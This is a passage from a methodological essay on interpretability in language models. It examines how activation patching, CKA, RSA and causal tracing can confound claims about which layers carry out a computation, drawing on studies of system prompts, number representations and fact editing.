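where a is the original activation, δ is the change that the patch makes, and M is a score computed from the output. If δ is zero, the effect must be zero. For small changes, the effect is roughly δ multiplied by the sensitivity of the output. Suppose the output is equally sensitive to two layers, changing by 0.1 for each unit of δ. If the runs differ by 10 units at one layer and 0.5 at the other, the patches have effects of 1 and 0.05, although the model relies on both layers equally.

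In an extreme case, used as a control, Pola and Balasubramanian patched tokens before the keyword, and the answer never switched. Tokens in a Llama model receive information only from earlier tokens, so these activations were the same in both runs and the patch changed nothing.

Usama and Chang treat CKA as a proxy for the size of the change. They prove that a small change in the activations can lower CKA only slightly, and they find that, within each of the 14 smaller models, the size of the change at the middle layer correlates with the share of affected layers (0.71 to 0.95). The low-CKA layers therefore probably received larger patches, and the researchers report no control for this. However, a high CKA score does not guarantee a small patch, because CKA ignores a shift shared by all inputs.

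Other studies have used similar controls. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) compares each real patch with 32 random patches of the same length and with one taken from a different operation. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) matches its ablations by how much they remove from the residual stream. For system prompts, researchers could add random vectors at the low-CKA layers, each the same length as the real difference. If these vectors reduced the amount of code just as much, the layers would be sensitive to any large disturbance.

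A model that produces gibberish also produces less code, so a drop in code could mean only that the model's output has broken down. *Test, then Route* (2026) guards against this problem in a task with two possible answers by counting a switch only if the model still gives those answers a combined probability of at least 30%.

Depth is another possible confound. If a patch doesn't change the system prompt's tokens, later layers can read the instruction from them again, and an earlier patch leaves more layers that can do so. In Phi-3.5, Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and most of the Qwen models, CKA fell most steeply in the last 6% of the network, so the low-CKA layers may have been mostly late ones. Comparing them with high-CKA layers at a similar depth would help separate the two explanations.

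The one failure is also hard to interpret. Usama and Chang attribute it to SmolLM2-1.7B having very few affected layers, about one of its 24, but Qwen-2.5-1.5B passed with about one of 28. In both models, most of the five patched layers must usually have been above the 0.95 threshold, so the test is weak evidence about whether that threshold is a good one.

High-CKA layers may matter too. Safety instructions affected only 7% of layers on average in the 14 smaller models, yet simple classifiers could identify the type of system prompt at every layer, with an average accuracy of 98%. Usama and Chang conclude that the models register safety instructions without deeply acting on them. But an instruction that added the same vector to every token would leave CKA at 1 and could still change the model's behaviour. They also cite evidence that a single direction controls whether a model refuses a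 request. Their patching experiment measured only code, so it can't show whether safety instructions work through high-CKA layers.

### Strong geometry with little effect

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) found that the layer with the clearest geometry for numbers had little influence on the task. The study used RSA to compare the distances between a language model's representations of 26 numbers with the differences between the numbers' logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 200. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the correlation reached 0.93 to 0.96 in the best-matching layers, which were in the second half of the network, but was only modest at layer 5.

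The causal test used questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger. Llama answered 78.6% correctly and Mistral-7B-Instruct 74.4%. At each chosen layer, Cacioli found a direction that predicted the logarithm of a number, shifted the activations along it, and measured the change in the probability of the answer. Ten random directions served as a control.

| Model and layer | Average change in probability | Ratio to the effect of a random direction |
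|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 5 | 0.028 | 4.07 |
| Llama, layer 23 (strongest RSA match) | 0.011 or 0.001 | 1.22 |
| Mistral, layer 13 | 0.011 | 2.85 |
| Mistral, layer 22 (strongest RSA match) | 0.001 | 2.29 |

The paper gives two different values for Llama's layer 23. It reports the larger one alongside an effect of random changes of 0.009, compared with 0.007 at layer 5. If those figures are right, the output was about as sensitive to random changes at layer 23 as at layer 5, so the weak result at layer 23 was specific to the number direction. In Mistral, the two ratios are too close to clearly distinguish the layers.

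The Llama result may have occurred because the model finished comparing the numbers before layer 23, while their geometry remained in the residual stream. Alternatively, the late layers may use the numbers in a way that the patch did not affect. Cacioli tested only one direction per layer, and many directions in the 4,096-dimensional space would have predicted the logarithms of the 26 numbers perfectly.

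The test was also exploratory. The planned version, which compared numbers written as digits, had found no causal effect, which Cacioli attributes to the models already answering almost every question correctly. Cacioli did not run a causal test on a third model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which had similar geometry. The study is therefore good evidence that geometry and causal influence can peak at different depths in one model, but weaker evidence that Llama's late layers don't contribute to the comparison.

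### Why patching does not settle location

Even a patch with a large, specific effect may not show where a computation happened, because the patched state contains the results of all the earlier layers. In the 30-layer example, suppose the output depends on the difference that layer 8 wrote. Copying the whole state from condition B into condition A would then transfer that difference whether the copy is made at layer 8, 12, 20 or 30. A graph of patching effects would rise at layer 8 and stay high, much as CKA drops there and stays below 1. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) makes this point about its own swaps, whose effects reflect both local influence and persistence across the network.

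Copying only one layer's update is more precise. In the example, only layer 8's update would transfer the difference. But a component whose update transfers the difference may be passing on something an earlier component computed.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, found evidence of this in models trained to follow instructions such as writing entirely in capital letters. They gave the same input to a base model and a version of it trained to follow instructions. In one experiment, they copied a component's activations from the trained model into the base model, and in another, they copied its weights. They measured how far each change restored an internal signal associated with following the instruction.

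For the capital-letters task in Llama-3.2-3B, copying activations pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed more to neurons in early layers. Deleting a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of the lost performance. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. The researchers infer that the neurons help create the signal and that the heads gather and route it.

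Copying weights locates only what differs between the two models. If the base model already performs part of the computation, the two models may have nearly the same weights for that part, and the method will miss it.

Research on editing facts shows how much different ideas of location can differ. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, adds noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". It then restores the original activations at a few neighbouring layers and measures how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers. Researchers have used the results to choose which layers to edit to change a model's answer.

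*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this approach on 652 facts in the language model GPT-J. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. This left little variation for tracing to explain, because the average success score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. But tracing also added at most 3.2 percentage points across other editing tasks and methods, where the choice of layer explained 58.5% on average.

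Later results are mixed. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that reached the same conclusion in more models, but *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked better at layers with larger tracing effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Across layers, the rank correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers.

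Park and Jo compared averages over many facts, whereas Hase and colleagues compared results fact by fact. Tracing might therefore identify a region that matters for facts in general without identifying the best layer to edit for a particular fact. Its results for a single fact can also change with the phrasing of the sentence. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20.

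Despite this mismatch, tracing may still be right about where a model carries a fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store the same fact, so an edit at one layer can override information from others. For the same reason, a successful edit is weak evidence of location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used classifiers to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a language model as the likely location of truthfulness. Standard edits to these heads made the model more truthful than standard edits to random heads did. But when the researchers optimised the edits, random heads often worked just as well. For five of 24 randomly chosen heads, editing that head alone was as effective as training the full model.

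### How to word a claim about location

The wording of a claim should depend on which of these possibilities the evidence has excluded.

| Wording | Evidence needed | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| "The state changes here" | The difference between two conditions first appears at this layer, and outliers or small samples do not explain it | The difference may not affect the output, or may have come from another token |
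| "This difference matters here" | Replacing the difference changes the output in the expected way, and more than a random change of the same size does | An earlier layer may have computed the difference |
| "This step is carried out here" | The layer receives the ingredients but not the result, its update supplies the result, and later layers use that update | Other layers may be able to carry out the same step |

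The system-prompt study supports the claim that states differ at the low-CKA layers. It also gives some support to the claim that these differences matter for writing code, but this second claim needs a control for patch size. The number study supports the claim that one direction matters at Llama's layer 5. Neither study shows that the layers it identifies carry out a particular step.

Patching can show that a layer carries information the output depends on, but it takes further evidence to show that the layer produced that information. Papers sometimes don't separate these two claims. For example, *Test, then Route* describes patching as a way to find which layers carry "which piece of the computation".

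*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) comes closer to locating a step. It studies how Llama answers questions that require adding a number to a weekday, month or hour. Patching suggests that the model copies the number to the last token at layer 15, then copies the day, month or hour, and has a result by about layer 18. To show that the layers in between do the addition, researchers could change the number those layers receive from 2 to 3 and check that the result moves forward by one day. They would also have to show that the result was not already present at an earlier layer or another token. Copying the whole state is too coarse for part of this test, because the number is already at the last token when the day arrives, so copying the state transfers both.

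A component can also specify an operation that other components perform. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns from examples to add 1 to the normal answer of a sum. The paper suggests that certain attention heads may write an instruction to add 1 that later layers execute. If so, patching those heads could change the answer by 1 even though the heads themselves do no addition.

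Some computations may have no single location. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) makes this claim about retrieving facts in its title. If two separate groups of layers can each retrieve the same fact, it is inaccurate to locate the retrieval in only one of them.
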